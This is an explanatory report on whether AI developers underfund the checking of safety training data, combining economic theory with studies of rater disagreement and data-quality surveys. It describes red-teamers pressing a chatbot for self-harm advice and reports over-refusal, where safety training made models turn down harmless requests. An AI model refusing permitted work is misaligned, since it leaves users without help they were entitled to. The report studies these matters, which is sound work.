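# Underinvestment in the quality of AI safety training data

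## What safety training data is and what underfunding would mean

A developer first trains a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, then trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Safety training data is the part of the later training data that teaches the model to refuse to cause harm, behave honestly and follow the developer's rules. Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better or safer one labelled. Red-team data records deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, with the outcomes labelled. Safety fine-tuning examples show the behaviour the developer wants, and the model trains on them directly.

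People have to produce this data and check it, and companies tend to skimp on work like checking. Haug, Zachariassen and van Liempd (2011), in *The costs of poor data quality*, observed that firms often neglect the upkeep of their business data even though bad records cost them a good deal. It is an open question whether AI developers treat safety data the same way. They already spend billions of dollars on human data, and their products can fail in public when the data is bad. But they mostly don't disclose how much of that money goes to safety or to checking.

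### From one prompt to a trained model

Suppose a contractor hired to make a chatbot misbehave poses as a user in Nairobi, talks about self-harm, and presses for advice that no chatbot should give. Anthropic collected attacks of this general kind for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Each red-teamer wrote a short description of their plan, talked freely with the chatbot, and then rated how successful their own attack had been.

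The chatbot gives two responses to the last message, both of which decline with sympathy. Response A gives the number of a US suicide hotline, while Response B asks where the user lives to suggest a local service. A rater compares them against a written guideline and picks one, and that choice is one item of preference data.

Guidelines can be quite mechanical. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified example from work at OpenAI, for requests that the model should flatly refuse. A response that briefly apologizes and says the model can't comply scores 7. Each bad trait, such as a judgmental tone, lowers the score by a point, and any disallowed content drops it to 1.

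Choices that look clerical also matter. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had raters pick the *more harmful* response in red-team conversations, which pushed each conversation further towards harm. The researchers later thought this had made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They also discarded comparisons where the rater had only the weakest preference and counted the rest equally, so the remaining labels didn't distinguish strong preferences from mild ones.

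The pairs then train a reward model, which gives a score *r* to any response. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the scores fix how often a rater would prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the scores are equal, A wins half the time, and when A's score is 2 higher, it wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The chatbot then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards responses that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. *SpecAlign* (2026) describes a general shift in that direction.

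The labels shape the result by either route. If raters keep picking response A, the chatbot learns to give a US phone number to people in Kenya. In a similar real case, Mu and colleagues found that some of their raters, when ranking responses about self-harm, favoured the ones with the US hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions.

Safety fine-tuning uses a separate set of examples and usually comes before the reinforcement learning. A person, or now often a model, writes the response that the chatbot should have given to the Nairobi message, and developers train the chatbot to reproduce it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current pipeline. One model receives the company's safety policy and a request, and writes several candidate answers with their reasoning. A judge model discards candidates that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless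 ones. Another model rewrites the remaining answers so that their reasoning no longer recites the policy. The company then trains a dedicated safety version of Beam on these answers without including the policy, and later merges its behaviour with that of a version trained for capability. People still contribute to the reinforcement learning material, which includes attacks by in-house red-teamers and outside vendors' workers.

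AI feedback, meaning labels or examples written by a model instead of a person, has its own quality problems. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) describes two problems with asking a model simply for "unsafe" examples. The examples reflect the model's own training instead of the policy in question, and many are harmless, which teaches the target model to refuse too much. Accuracy also depends on which model does the grading. Mu and colleagues had models of four sizes judge simple statements about responses, such as whether a response contained a short apology, and average accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest.

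Laboratory staff normally write the policies, and vendors recruit and screen most of the raters and red-teamers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, workers from outside data platforms do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card's one-paragraph section on these workers gives no volumes or budgets. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) cites an Anthropic risk report that says roughly 50,000 people had access through the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated around 133 million exchanges. The count doesn't separate safety work from other work.

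### Where curation comes in

Curation means choosing, checking, correcting, documenting, updating and retiring data, as distinct from producing it. For the Nairobi pair, it starts before any rater sees the two responses. Someone drafts the guideline, tests it, rewrites the parts that people interpret differently, and trains the raters on the result. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to find gaps in its rules before having five people label each item independently. Five labels cost roughly five times as much as one, so cutting repeat labels is an obvious way to save money.

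Someone also has to settle disagreements between labellers. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test set for AI tutors rather than training data, gives an example of how this works. In the final stage, three workers labelled each item and the majority label was used. When all three differed, as they did on 152 of 3,600 items, a senior researcher decided. The same researcher reviewed another 57 items on which two earlier stages had disagreed, and 21 of those were removed from the dataset.

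Deduplication, documentation and versioning come later and are easier to put off. Deduplication removes near-copies, so that fifty rewordings of one attack don't count as fifty attacks. Documentation records who labelled what, and under which rule. Versioning links each label to the guideline in force at the time, so a team can find the labels that a new rule has made obsolete. *Data Excellence for AI* (Aroyo, Lease and colleagues, 2021) reports on a workshop of researchers and practitioners who left open how much documentation is enough under a deadline.

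Safety data also becomes outdated. Mu and colleagues point out that guidelines change as models gain abilities and users change their habits, and that relabelling is slow and expensive. Labels for a chatbot that only talks may be of little use for an agent that runs code or sends email. Reflection AI now trains on tool-use tasks with prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads). A dataset built around a fixed list of harms has no category for such attacks until someone adds one, and *SpecAlign* criticizes well-known public safety datasets for this limitation.

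### Why a safety label is harder to check than an address

A returned letter shows that a customer's address is wrong. But if five raters compare the two Nairobi responses and three pick A, it is harder to tell what went wrong, if anything.

Maybe the guideline told raters to check where the user lives, and three of them missed it. That mistake is the only case here of label noise, meaning a label that differs from what a careful judge applying the stated rule would give. Maybe the guideline said to prefer the response that directs the user to help, and A does this more plainly because it gives a phone number. In that case, the raters correctly followed a bad rule. Or maybe all the raters understood the rule but disagree about whether a chatbot should question a person in distress at all.

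*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreement between annotators to operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. Mistakes call for better training and quality control, a vague policy needs rewriting, and a clash of values needs someone to decide how to accommodate the different views. The researchers studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, and fitted a short set of readable rules to each person's labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user behaved badly, although the task was to judge the chatbot's response. Others marked down responses that changed the subject instead of refusing, although the policy left unclear whether that was acceptable. The usual practice of taking a majority vote hides these disagreements and their causes.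 The researchers acknowledge that a vague rule and a clash of values can be hard to tell apart, since clarifying the rule often means taking a side.

Hiring experts doesn't necessarily make ratings more consistent. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who rated AI responses about mental health disagreed because they worked from different frameworks and norms. More training on the same guideline would probably not have made them agree.

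A rater may also have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that one person scored the same routine chatbot greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person scored a request to override a reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0. Dropping the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, though the researchers leave open whether doing so would improve a reward model. Asking the same person twice catches this instability but misses a rater who misreads the criterion the same way every time.

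So agreement among raters is fairly weak evidence of quality. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish reliability (whether the labels would come out the same again) from validity (whether they capture what the developer cares about), and add fidelity to the real world and ease of maintenance. If all five raters had picked the US hotline, the labels would have been perfectly reliable but still wrong for Nairobi. When Aroyo and colleagues wrote, there was no standard measure of data quality.

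### What "underfunded" means

Haug and colleagues argue that firms should improve their data only up to the point where another round of checking would cost more than it saves. Safety data is underfunded when spending is below that point, meaning that another dollar would return more than a dollar of benefit.

Whether safety training data is underfunded depends on whose benefit counts. Let *x* be the spending, *F(x)* the benefit to the firm and *S(x)* the benefit to everyone, including the firm, and assume that returns diminish. The data is underfunded for the firm if *F′(x)* > 1 and for society if *S′(x)* > 1. Suppose a developer could spend another $1 million on rechecking its self-harm labels, which would save it $700,000 in lawsuits and lost customers and prevent $2 million of harm to other people. Then *F′* is about 0.7 and *S′* about 2.7, so the data is underfunded for society but not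 for the firm.

That gap can arise without anyone being careless. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. The provider may invest less in safety than would maximise industry profit or welfare, because it doesn't collect the full value that its investment creates. Competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest *more* in safety than would maximise industry profit. Tsoy's model covers safety investment in general, of which data is one part.

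A firm can also underfund by its own standard if it misjudges *F*, which would be the closer parallel to neglected business records. Nobody observes *F′* or *S′* directly. A dataset full of bad labels doesn't prove underfunding, because fixing the labels might cost more than it is worth, or the developer might have spent a lot of money badly.

### Three claims that can come apart

The complaint that developers underfund safety data runs together three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

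The total-spending claim is that AI developers spend too little on human data overall. The amount they spend is not enough to show whether this is true. Evidence that developers who buy more human data get improvements worth more than the price would support the claim, provided more such improvements are still available. The claim is weaker if extra human data adds little, or if AI feedback does the same job for less.

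The safety-share claim is that too little of the spending on data goes to safety data. Safety examples make up 1.6% of the fine-tuning set for the dedicated safety version of Reflection AI's Beam, and safety tasks have a 5% weight in its reinforcement learning. These low figures don't establish the claim, because they are shares of a training mix rather than a budget, and one human-written attack may cost far more than a machine-written coding exercise. The company also dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably. More safety training can also do harm. During that reinforcement-learning stage, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%, although a later stage restored most of the lost compliance. A better test would be to move a fixed sum from other data to safety data and compare what the developer and the public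 gain with what they lose. The claim would be weaker if harmful answers barely declined or if needless refusals offset the gain.

Another claim, about quality control, is that too little of the spending on safety data goes to curation compared with production. An obvious test is to spend the same budget either on new pairs or on rechecking old pairs and repairing the guideline. The claim would be supported if rechecking produced a safer model with no more needless refusals, and weakened if the new pairs worked better or training averaged out the bad labels. A budget with no line for checking would also suggest that too little is spent on it, though the vendor's price may include some. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full testing of labels is expensive and suggest repeating a small subset of items, but they don't know how little testing would be enough.

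Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and none is enough alone. Economic theory gives reasons why firms might neglect checking data, but does not show that they do. Company surveys and interviews with practitioners do describe neglect, though these accounts are self-reported and mostly concern ordinary data rather than safety data. Prices and budgets show what developers bought, but not how much it was worth. An audit can count bad labels without showing that they harm a model. Experiments can show this harm, though often in simpler conditions than those at an AI laboratory. Laboratories' accounts of their own failures concern real products, but cover only the failures they chose to publish. Trials of remedies come closest to showing what additional spending would achieve, provided that someone also measures the cost.

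## Economic theory of why preventive data work loses out

Checking safety data is preventive work. If a curator catches labels that favour answers with a US hotline number, the chatbot never gives that number to someone in Nairobi, and nobody sees the harm that the check prevented. Economists and management researchers have proposed several reasons why organisations underinvest in such work. Most of them were writing about factories, schools or used cars, so their arguments apply to safety data only where their assumptions hold.

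### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, tried to explain why firms keep abandoning quality programmes that work well for the firms that stick with them. They drew on over a dozen case studies in industries including telecommunications, semiconductors, oil and cars. The title quotes an engineer at a car company.

In their model, performance depends on hours worked and on the capability of the process, which in a factory means usable output per hour. Capability is a stock that grows, after a delay, when people spend time on improvement, and erodes as machines wear out and procedures go out of date. A team that works 20% longer may produce 20% more, but only while the overtime lasts. An increase in capability makes later hours more productive too.

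For a team that makes safety data, output might be the number of usable labelled pairs per week. Capability would include a clear guideline, raters who understand it, and a record of which version of the guideline each label followed. Repenning and Sterman expect improvements to wear off sooner where products and staff change quickly, and both change quickly at AI companies.

Suppose managers want 100,000 pairs this month and the team is on course for 80,000. The managers can press people to label more, which Repenning and Sterman call the work-harder loop. Or they can have someone fix the labeling guideline so that fewer pairs need redoing, which is the work-smarter loop. The fix takes longer and might not succeed, so managers with a deadline tend to choose pressure. At first, people respond by giving up breaks and evenings.

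Once the team can't work any more hours, it can only label more by spending less time on improvement. It stops labelling items twice and writing documentation, and this month's count goes up. This is the shortcuts loop. It feeds a fourth loop, reinvestment, which can run in either direction. If the team's capability is rising, it meets its targets with time to spare and can use that time for further improvement. The downward spiral is called the capability trap: a team whose capability is falling misses its targets, comes under more pressure and cuts improvement again.

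Shortcuts are tempting because capability doesn't fall as soon as maintenance stops. A factory supervisor who postpones maintenance gets higher output and lower costs until the breakdowns begin. One product development group in the case studies wanted to build a library of reusable designs, but its engineers could finish their own projects sooner by not documenting their work for the library, and the group never got the reuse it had hoped for. Dataset documentation involves a similar tradeoff, since skipping it saves one person time now but causes problems for someone else later.

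Repenning and Sterman think managers usually learn the wrong lesson instead of correcting the problem, because they see output more clearly than how people achieved it. In one of their examples, managers need six more productive hours a week from each worker. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and take the other four from training and improvement. The managers see a gain of six hours, credit their own toughness, and overestimate its effect by a factor of three. When capability later declines, they conclude that people are slacking again. Meanwhile, the firm promotes people who rescue troubled projects, and those people tend to favour others like themselves.

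A firm can be in the trap and still spend a lot. In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, while its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. Breakdowns had pulled mechanics away from planned maintenance, which led to more breakdowns. Some of its plants later got out of the trap. An AI company could likewise have a large budget for human data but neglect checking it, if much of the money goes to replacing bad batches. So a large budget is weak evidence against the quality-control claim.

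It is unclear how well this theory applies to AI laboratories. The model assumes that organisations have little slack, but a rich developer can hire more raters, though it may find it harder to hire more people who know its safety policy well enough to repair it. The evidence also comes from case studies, which help explain how a process unfolds but are poor for estimating how common it is. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract, extends the idea to health care, public infrastructure and social services, but only as a hypothesis.

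Not every cut leads to decline. Repenning and Henderson (2010), in *Making the Numbers?*, modelled firms that manage their earnings at the expense of capability. Above a critical level of capability, this has few lasting consequences, but below it the firm can tip into an accelerating decline. The journal version of *Making the Numbers?* cites a sizeable body of research in which firms were often rewarded for sacrificing long-term investment. A laboratory that skips one round of label checks before a launch may therefore be making a sensible choice. The danger is greater if it skips them before every launch or if its data was already poor. Nobody has worked out where the threshold would be for safety data.

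The trap matters here partly because it would lead a firm to spend less on checking data than its own goals justify. Lyneis and Sterman (2016), in *How to Save a Leaky Ship*, studied a similar puzzle: why organisations pass up energy-efficiency investments that would benefit both society and their own finances. If data curation is similar, better management could fix some of the problem without new laws.

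### Paying for what is easy to count

Pay can discourage careful work even when people have plenty of time for it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

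Suppose a vendor pays raters $1 per comparison. Reading both responses carefully takes six minutes, while glancing at them takes two. A careful rater then earns $10 an hour and a careless one earns $30. If nobody can tell their labels apart, the vendor is paying people to be careless. (These figures are only illustrative.)

The mathematics starts with a task that doesn't interfere with any other. The best bonus rate is then

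α = B′ / (1 + r C″ σ²)

Here B′ is the value of a little more effort to the employer, r is the worker's aversion to risk, C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. If the measurement is perfect, σ² is zero and the worker should receive the full value of the extra effort. As the noise grows, pay depends more on luck, so the bonus should shrink.

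Holmstrom and Milgrom's main addition is that tasks compete for the same attention, so the right bonus for a task the employer can measure depends on how badly the employer measures the other one. If the job is worthless without some effort on an unmeasurable part, the best contract can be a flat wage with no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. That seems plausible for a salaried specialist, but less so for an anonymous contractor who finds the work tedious or upsetting.

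The same reasoning applies to equipment maintenance. A worker on piece rates may run a machine hard and neglect its upkeep, particularly if the employer owns the machine and can't easily measure its condition. A safety dataset is an asset of this kind, since the laboratory owns it and outside raters add to it. Paying them per label gives them no reason to write a note about an ambiguous case or report that a rule makes no sense. If the theory is right, the dataset would grow on schedule while its guidelines and documentation deteriorated. Researchers' career rewards could have a similar effect inside the laboratory.

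One response is to separate the jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, each task should have one person responsible for it, and the tasks that are hardest to measure should go to a different person from the easiest. A laboratory could pay one group for volume and another a salary to maintain the guideline. But Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model overstates how freely an employer can divide work. For example, the rater who chooses between two responses has to be the one who reads them properly, even if someone else maintains the documentation.

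Piece rates don't always produce shoddy work. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that they are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that employers who use them often monitor quality carefully. So the prediction that contract labour will produce bad safety data applies only where pay depends on volume and checks are weak.

### When the buyer can't see quality

A laboratory that buys labels may also know less about them than the vendor does. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this kind of ignorance can destroy a market, using the sale of used cars. ("Lemons" are bad cars.)

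In his example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a potential buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both would gain from every sale. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at the same price, *p*. Only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of *p*/2, which makes it worth three-quarters of *p* to a buyer. Nobody will pay *p* for that, and at a lower price more owners of good cars refuse to sell, so no cars are sold at any price.

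A vendor might train its raters and label difficult items three times. If a laboratory can't distinguish its batches from those of a careless competitor, it will pay both the same. The careful vendor then has to drop the extra checks or lose money on every batch. Prices in such a market would be a poor guide to quality, and vendors would first cut the quality work that buyers can't observe.

The lemons argument assumes that the seller knows more than the buyer. Vendors know who labelled a batch, how long it took and whether anyone reviewed it, but they may know no better than the laboratory whether a contested judgement about self-harm is right. Akerlof found that trade recovers when both sides are equally uncertain, because buyers can then pay for expected quality. The argument is therefore better at explaining hidden shortcuts than honest disagreement about hard cases.

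*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how many labels a buyer would have to inspect. In its model, a rater pays attention to a fraction η of comparisons and answers the rest effectively at random. An expert relabels a sample, and the buyer counts how often the expert and the rater agree.

On close calls, agreement with an expert is a poor measure of whether a rater is paying attention. Suppose that 60% of people would prefer response A, and that the expert also has a 60% chance of choosing it. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, a rater who always pays attention will agree with the expert 52% of the time. A rater who guesses on a fifth of the items will agree 51.6% of the time, and it would take an enormous sample to tell the two apart. If both chances are 95% instead, the agreement rates are 90.5% and 82.4%, a difference that is much easier to detect.

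The researchers then looked at four real preference datasets. On three of them, even an ideal test needed around 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. On the fourth, where most preferences were clear, far fewer would be enough. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, experts would have to redo a few hundred of them. As Liu and colleagues point out, a company that can afford this could just have the experts do the labelling, and it would still have to work out how to assess the experts.

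Waiting to see how the chatbot performs doesn't help much. The results come late and depend on data from many raters, so a laboratory can rarely trace a bad answer to one person's work.

### Harm to outsiders, and data that rivals can use

Even a company with perfect information about its labels might invest less in their quality than would be best for everyone, because some of the harm from bad labels falls on people who are neither its owners nor its customers. Economists call this an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images of people who never agreed to them, where the victims bear much of the harm. Companies also have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

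This suggests that a company's incentive to check its labels should depend on the type of harm they prevent. The company has a good reason to check labels that stop a chatbot from insulting its user, because those protect the product. Labels that stop the chatbot from helping a user harass an ex-partner mainly protect someone else, so the company gains little from getting them right unless the harassment leads to a lawsuit or a scandal.

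Competition could make this worse. The same report notes that a company may lose customers to a less cautious rival if it delays a release for more testing. Its predecessor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), cited theory and studies of other industries in which highly competitive firms underinvested in safety, under conditions such as high fixed costs and strong network effects. It also acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

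Developers also have too little incentive to fix datasets they share. Suppose ten developers use the same public preference dataset, and correcting it would cost $2 million but save each of them $500,000. Together they would save $5 million, but no developer would pay $2 million to save $500,000, and each would prefer that another did it. The corrected dataset is a public good, because one developer's use doesn't limit another's and no developer can be excluded. A secret dataset avoids this problem because its owner keeps the benefit of fixing it, but several companies may separately pay to fix the same mistakes.

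A similar problem arises in Tsoy's economic model, where the AI provider underinvests in safety. When the provider adds safety data, all the firms that build on its AI model benefit. They may then invest less in safety themselves, though total safety investment doesn't fall. The firms would sometimes be willing, as a group, to pay the provider to do more, but they don't because each negotiates its fee separately.

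### An illustrative incident

A developer may skip curation that would be worthwhile for society because outsiders bear much of the loss from an incident. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on curation to cut the chance of a serious incident in the coming year from 5% to 3%. An incident would cost the developer $50 million and outsiders $200 million. Curation would then reduce the developer's expected loss by only $1 million, half of what it spent, even though the total expected loss would fall by $5 million.

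The curation lowers the chance of an incident by two percentage points. The developer's expected benefit is therefore 2% of $50 million, or $1 million. This is less than the $2 million cost, so the developer declines. Outsiders would have gained an expected $4 million, bringing the total expected benefit to $5 million. Each dollar spent on curation would return, on average, 50 cents to the developer and $2.50 to society as a whole.

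The developer breaks even when an incident would cost it $100 million. Several changes could push its loss past that point:

| Situation | Developer's loss from an incident | Expected benefit of curation | Does it pay for curation? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original example | $50 million | $1 million | No |
| Courts make it cover 30% of outsiders' losses | $110 million | $2.2 million | Yes |
| Customers leave, costing it another $60 million | $110 million | $2.2 million | Yes |
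| A larger developer has three times as much to lose | $150 million | $3 million | Yes |

Liability moves part of the loss from outsiders to the developer, which changes the developer's decision but not the total benefit. This works only if courts can connect the incident to the developer. If they do so only half the time, the developer must expect to pay more than 50% of outsiders' losses in those cases, rather than more than 25%, for curation to be worth buying. In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents also raise total safety investment, though they reduce profits and might slow adoption. Cheaper curation would also work, because the original developer would buy it without liability or fines at any price below $1 million.

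The example assumes that the developer knows all these numbers. Suppose an incident would cost it $150 million, but its managers think it would cost $50 million. They would turn down an investment worth $3 million to their own company. The firm would then be underinvesting by its own standard, even if the incident harmed no one else.

Experience would be slow to correct them. If the same risks applied every year, a developer that never paid for curation would have about a 60% chance of going ten years without an incident, compared with about 74% for one that paid every year. Most managers in either position would see no incident, and those who had saved the money would look more efficient.

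In an interview for MIT Sloan's *Nelson Repenning, PhD ’96*, Repenning argues that safety at refineries and power plants is the easiest thing to cut in a difficult year, because usually nothing happens afterwards. He recommends recording near misses, but has seen managers take a rise in reports to mean that safety is getting worse. When a team starts auditing its labels and its count of known errors jumps, managers could likewise conclude that the data is getting worse, even though the data hasn't changed.

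Repenning contrasts this with a consumer website, where a company can release a change over the weekend, lose a few sales and fix the defect. A chatbot resembles both cases. Users will complain within hours if it refuses too many harmless requests, and the developer can adjust it. But the developer may not learn for years that it would help with a rare and very serious crime.

### Why low spending might be reasonable

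There is also a decent theoretical case against expecting underinvestment, because unsafe answers can drive customers away. In Tsoy's model, each downstream firm gains from a safer model partly by taking sales from competitors, so these firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. When competition is intense enough, they also spend more than would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which is profits plus the benefit consumers get from the products.

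That is a reason to doubt that competition always erodes safety, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. This measure of market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so safety spending that is "too much" by this measure could still be too little for the public. The main model also leaves out catastrophic risks. More competition doesn't always increase safety spending, because each company has less profit to protect when it has more rivals. The model also treats safety investment as the number of data points collected, with no separate decision about whether to check them, so it is more relevant to the safety-share claim than to the quality-control claim.

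Size can also strengthen a company's incentive to invest in safety data. In Tsoy's model, the provider's return on safety data grows with the number of firms it serves. And if nearly everyone uses a company's products, many of the people it harms are its own customers. Neither effect does much to help victims who cannot make the company pay.

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies for the lemons problem. A brand name lets buyers retaliate against a seller by no longer buying from it, and a large laboratory that places orders every month is well placed to do that to a vendor. Over time, the laboratory may learn which vendors skimp on quality, even if it can't judge an individual batch.

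Checking individual raters may also cost less than expert review. Liu and colleagues propose slipping some items in twice to see whether the rater gives the same answer. If an attentive rater has a 5% chance of changing their answer, their two labels should match 95% of the time, compared with 86% for someone who guesses on a fifth of the items. This gap stays the same however divided the public is, so the test is much better suited to items on which opinion is closely split. Like any repeat test, it checks effort more than accuracy.

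A company can link bonuses to such checks. Liu and colleagues find that as the company checks more items, simple bonus contracts approach the results it would get if it could observe quality directly. These contracts work better when the bonus rises steadily with measured quality than when it depends on passing a single threshold. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tests selected "golden questions" in preference data and finds that they reveal raters' behaviour better than the instructed attention checks that surveys traditionally use. With these tools, a laboratory might get decent labels without reviewing many of them.

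Finally, a small curation budget might be efficient because more data or more checking would add little value. Tsoy assumes that the cost of accidents falls with the amount of safety data, *n*, in proportion to 1/*n*^β. If β is 0.5, going from 10,000 to 40,000 examples would halve the avoidable cost, and halving it again would take 160,000, so at some point it makes sense to stop adding data. The same may be true of checking if training averages out scattered label errors, or if a model can check labels nearly as well as a person for a fraction of the price.

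### Predictions that evidence could test

These theories can all explain too little checking, but they predict shortages in different places. If the capability trap is at work, checking should shrink as deadlines approach, and the resulting problems should surface well after the people responsible have hit their targets. Interviews could reveal this pattern. The trap should also lead developers to skip checks that would have paid for themselves. Testing this would take an experiment that records costs as well as improvements in the model.

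Under the multitask model, raters paid per item should produce worse labels than raters paid hourly when checks are weak, and the gap should narrow as checks improve. Documentation should also be worse than the number of labels would suggest. If the problem is a market for lemons, higher pay should improve quality only slightly where preferences are close calls, and more where a buyer can easily see which response is better.

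If externalities cause underinvestment in data quality, labels about harm to third parties should be less accurate than labels about rude or embarrassing answers. An audit could test this, but it would have to compare labels of about equal difficulty, because judgements about third parties may be harder to make. The public-good argument implies that known errors should remain in shared datasets longer than in private ones, but outsiders can check only the shared datasets.

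The opposing view, that developers already spend about the right amount on curation, can also be tested. If it is correct, moving money from new labels to rechecking should gain them little. If rechecking repeatedly gains them more than new labels do, it will be hard to argue that the low spending was efficient.

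## Company surveys on the cost and neglect of poor data

Complaints that companies neglect their data go back decades. Many of the best-known come from Thomas Redman, who worked on data quality at AT&T Bell Laboratories and later became a consultant. His 1995 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Improve Data Quality for Competitive Advantage*, described the laboratory's findings. Poor data seemed to be the norm, but many managers didn't know how good their data was and perhaps assumed their IT systems kept it perfect. Redman thought only senior executives could fix much of the poor data, because of the office politics involved.

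According to Haug and colleagues, he reported three years later that between 0.5% and 30% of data fields contained errors, and that poor data cost companies 8–12% of their revenue. But he gave no references for the error rates, and the cost estimates came from three proprietary studies.

### The Friday Afternoon Measurement

Redman later designed a data quality test short enough to fit into a Friday afternoon. He explained to Smith, in *A Conversation with Tom Redman*, that people never seemed to have time to measure their data, and that many started thinking about the weekend around lunchtime on Fridays.

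A manager picks an activity, such as opening customer accounts, and pulls the records from the last 100 times the department did it. A small team that knows the work marks the errors in them. The score is the number of records with no critical error.

In *Assessing data quality*, Nagle, Redman and Sammon (2020) analysed 75 of these measurements, which they had collected over two years. On average, 47% of recent records had at least one critical error. Only 3% of the measurements scored 97 or more, the level the researchers considered acceptable.

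These results look worse than Redman's earlier error rates partly because they count whole records instead of fields. If a record has ten important fields, errors occur independently, and 6% of fields are wrong, about 46% of records will contain an error. To score 97, a department would have to get each field right about 99.7% of the time. A department can therefore do badly on this test even when most of its entries are correct. Counting whole records may be the right standard for delivery addresses, since a parcel goes astray if any line is wrong.

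A sample of 100 records is large enough to tell a bad department from a good one. The sample of executives is a bigger weakness. Smith describes the participants as students in Redman's "Ireland program", and managers who take such a course may not be typical. They might have signed up because their data was bad, or been more careful than most. They also reviewed their own departments' work, so the scores depend on what each manager considered a critical error. The study is decent evidence that bad records are common, but 47% isn't a reliable estimate for companies in general.

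An AI laboratory could run the same test on its last 100 safety labels, but the test would catch only mistakes in applying the labeling guidelines, not flaws in the guidelines themselves.

### The hidden data factory

According to *Bad Data Costs the U.S. $3 Trillion Per Year* (Redman, 2016), companies can function with so many wrong records because the people who use the data quietly correct it. Redman calls this work the "hidden data factory."

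Suppose a sales department enters 100 orders a day and gets ten of the addresses wrong. The delivery department spends three minutes checking each order, or five hours in total. It catches eight of the mistakes and takes 15 minutes to fix each one, which adds two hours. The other two parcels go to the wrong place, and staff spend an hour on each, apologizing to the customer and redelivering it. Delivery staff therefore spend nine hours a day, more than one full-time job, dealing with errors that the sales department made.

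The accounts record those nine hours as delivery wages, with no budget line of their own, and the sales department looks efficient because it enters orders quickly. Someone in delivery could ask sales to find out why the addresses are wrong, but the vans leave at noon and correcting the addresses by hand is faster.

At $30 an hour and 250 working days a year, the nine hours a day cost about $67,500 a year. If a better order form cost the sales department $10,000 a year and eliminated half of this work, the company would gain almost $24,000 a year, but the sales manager would see only the $10,000 expense. This loss falls entirely on the company, unlike harm to outsiders, so the company is underfunding data quality even by its own standard.

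Haug and colleagues describe a car parts supplier with about 8,500 products and over 10,000 customers. Two managers and some of the marketing staff collected competitors' prices by hand, and sometimes recorded the same price twice. The chief operating officer estimated that this unnecessary work cost the wages of two full-time marketing employees. The company also guessed that not knowing which customers were profitable cost it 5–7% of its fixed costs. These are one company's estimates of its own waste, but they at least refer to identifiable work.

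Hidden factories complicate the claim that AI developers spend too little on curation. An engineer who spends two days deleting contradictory labels from a vendor's batch is doing curation, though the employer would probably record the work as research. A laboratory with no budget for checking data might therefore still do a lot of it, late and at engineers' salaries. Redman told Smith that organisations are "simultaneously wasting too much and investing too little", meaning that they pay for endless corrections but not for prevention.

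### How much checking is worth paying for

To set a sensible budget for data quality, a company would have to compare the cost of checking data with the cost of errors. *A Classification and Analysis of Data Quality Costs* (Eppler and Helfert, 2004) lists both. Bad data costs money directly, when staff verify it, re-enter it or compensate a customer, and indirectly, through lost reputation and poor decisions. Preventing, detecting and repairing errors also costs money. Eppler and Helfert offered the list as a step towards a method of cost-benefit analysis.

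Haug and colleagues advise companies to stop checking their data once another round costs more than it saves. They base this advice on a simple model in which a company fixes its most damaging errors first, so losses from poor data fall steeply and then level off, while the cost of maintenance rises in a straight line. The best stopping point in this model is where the sum of the two is lowest.

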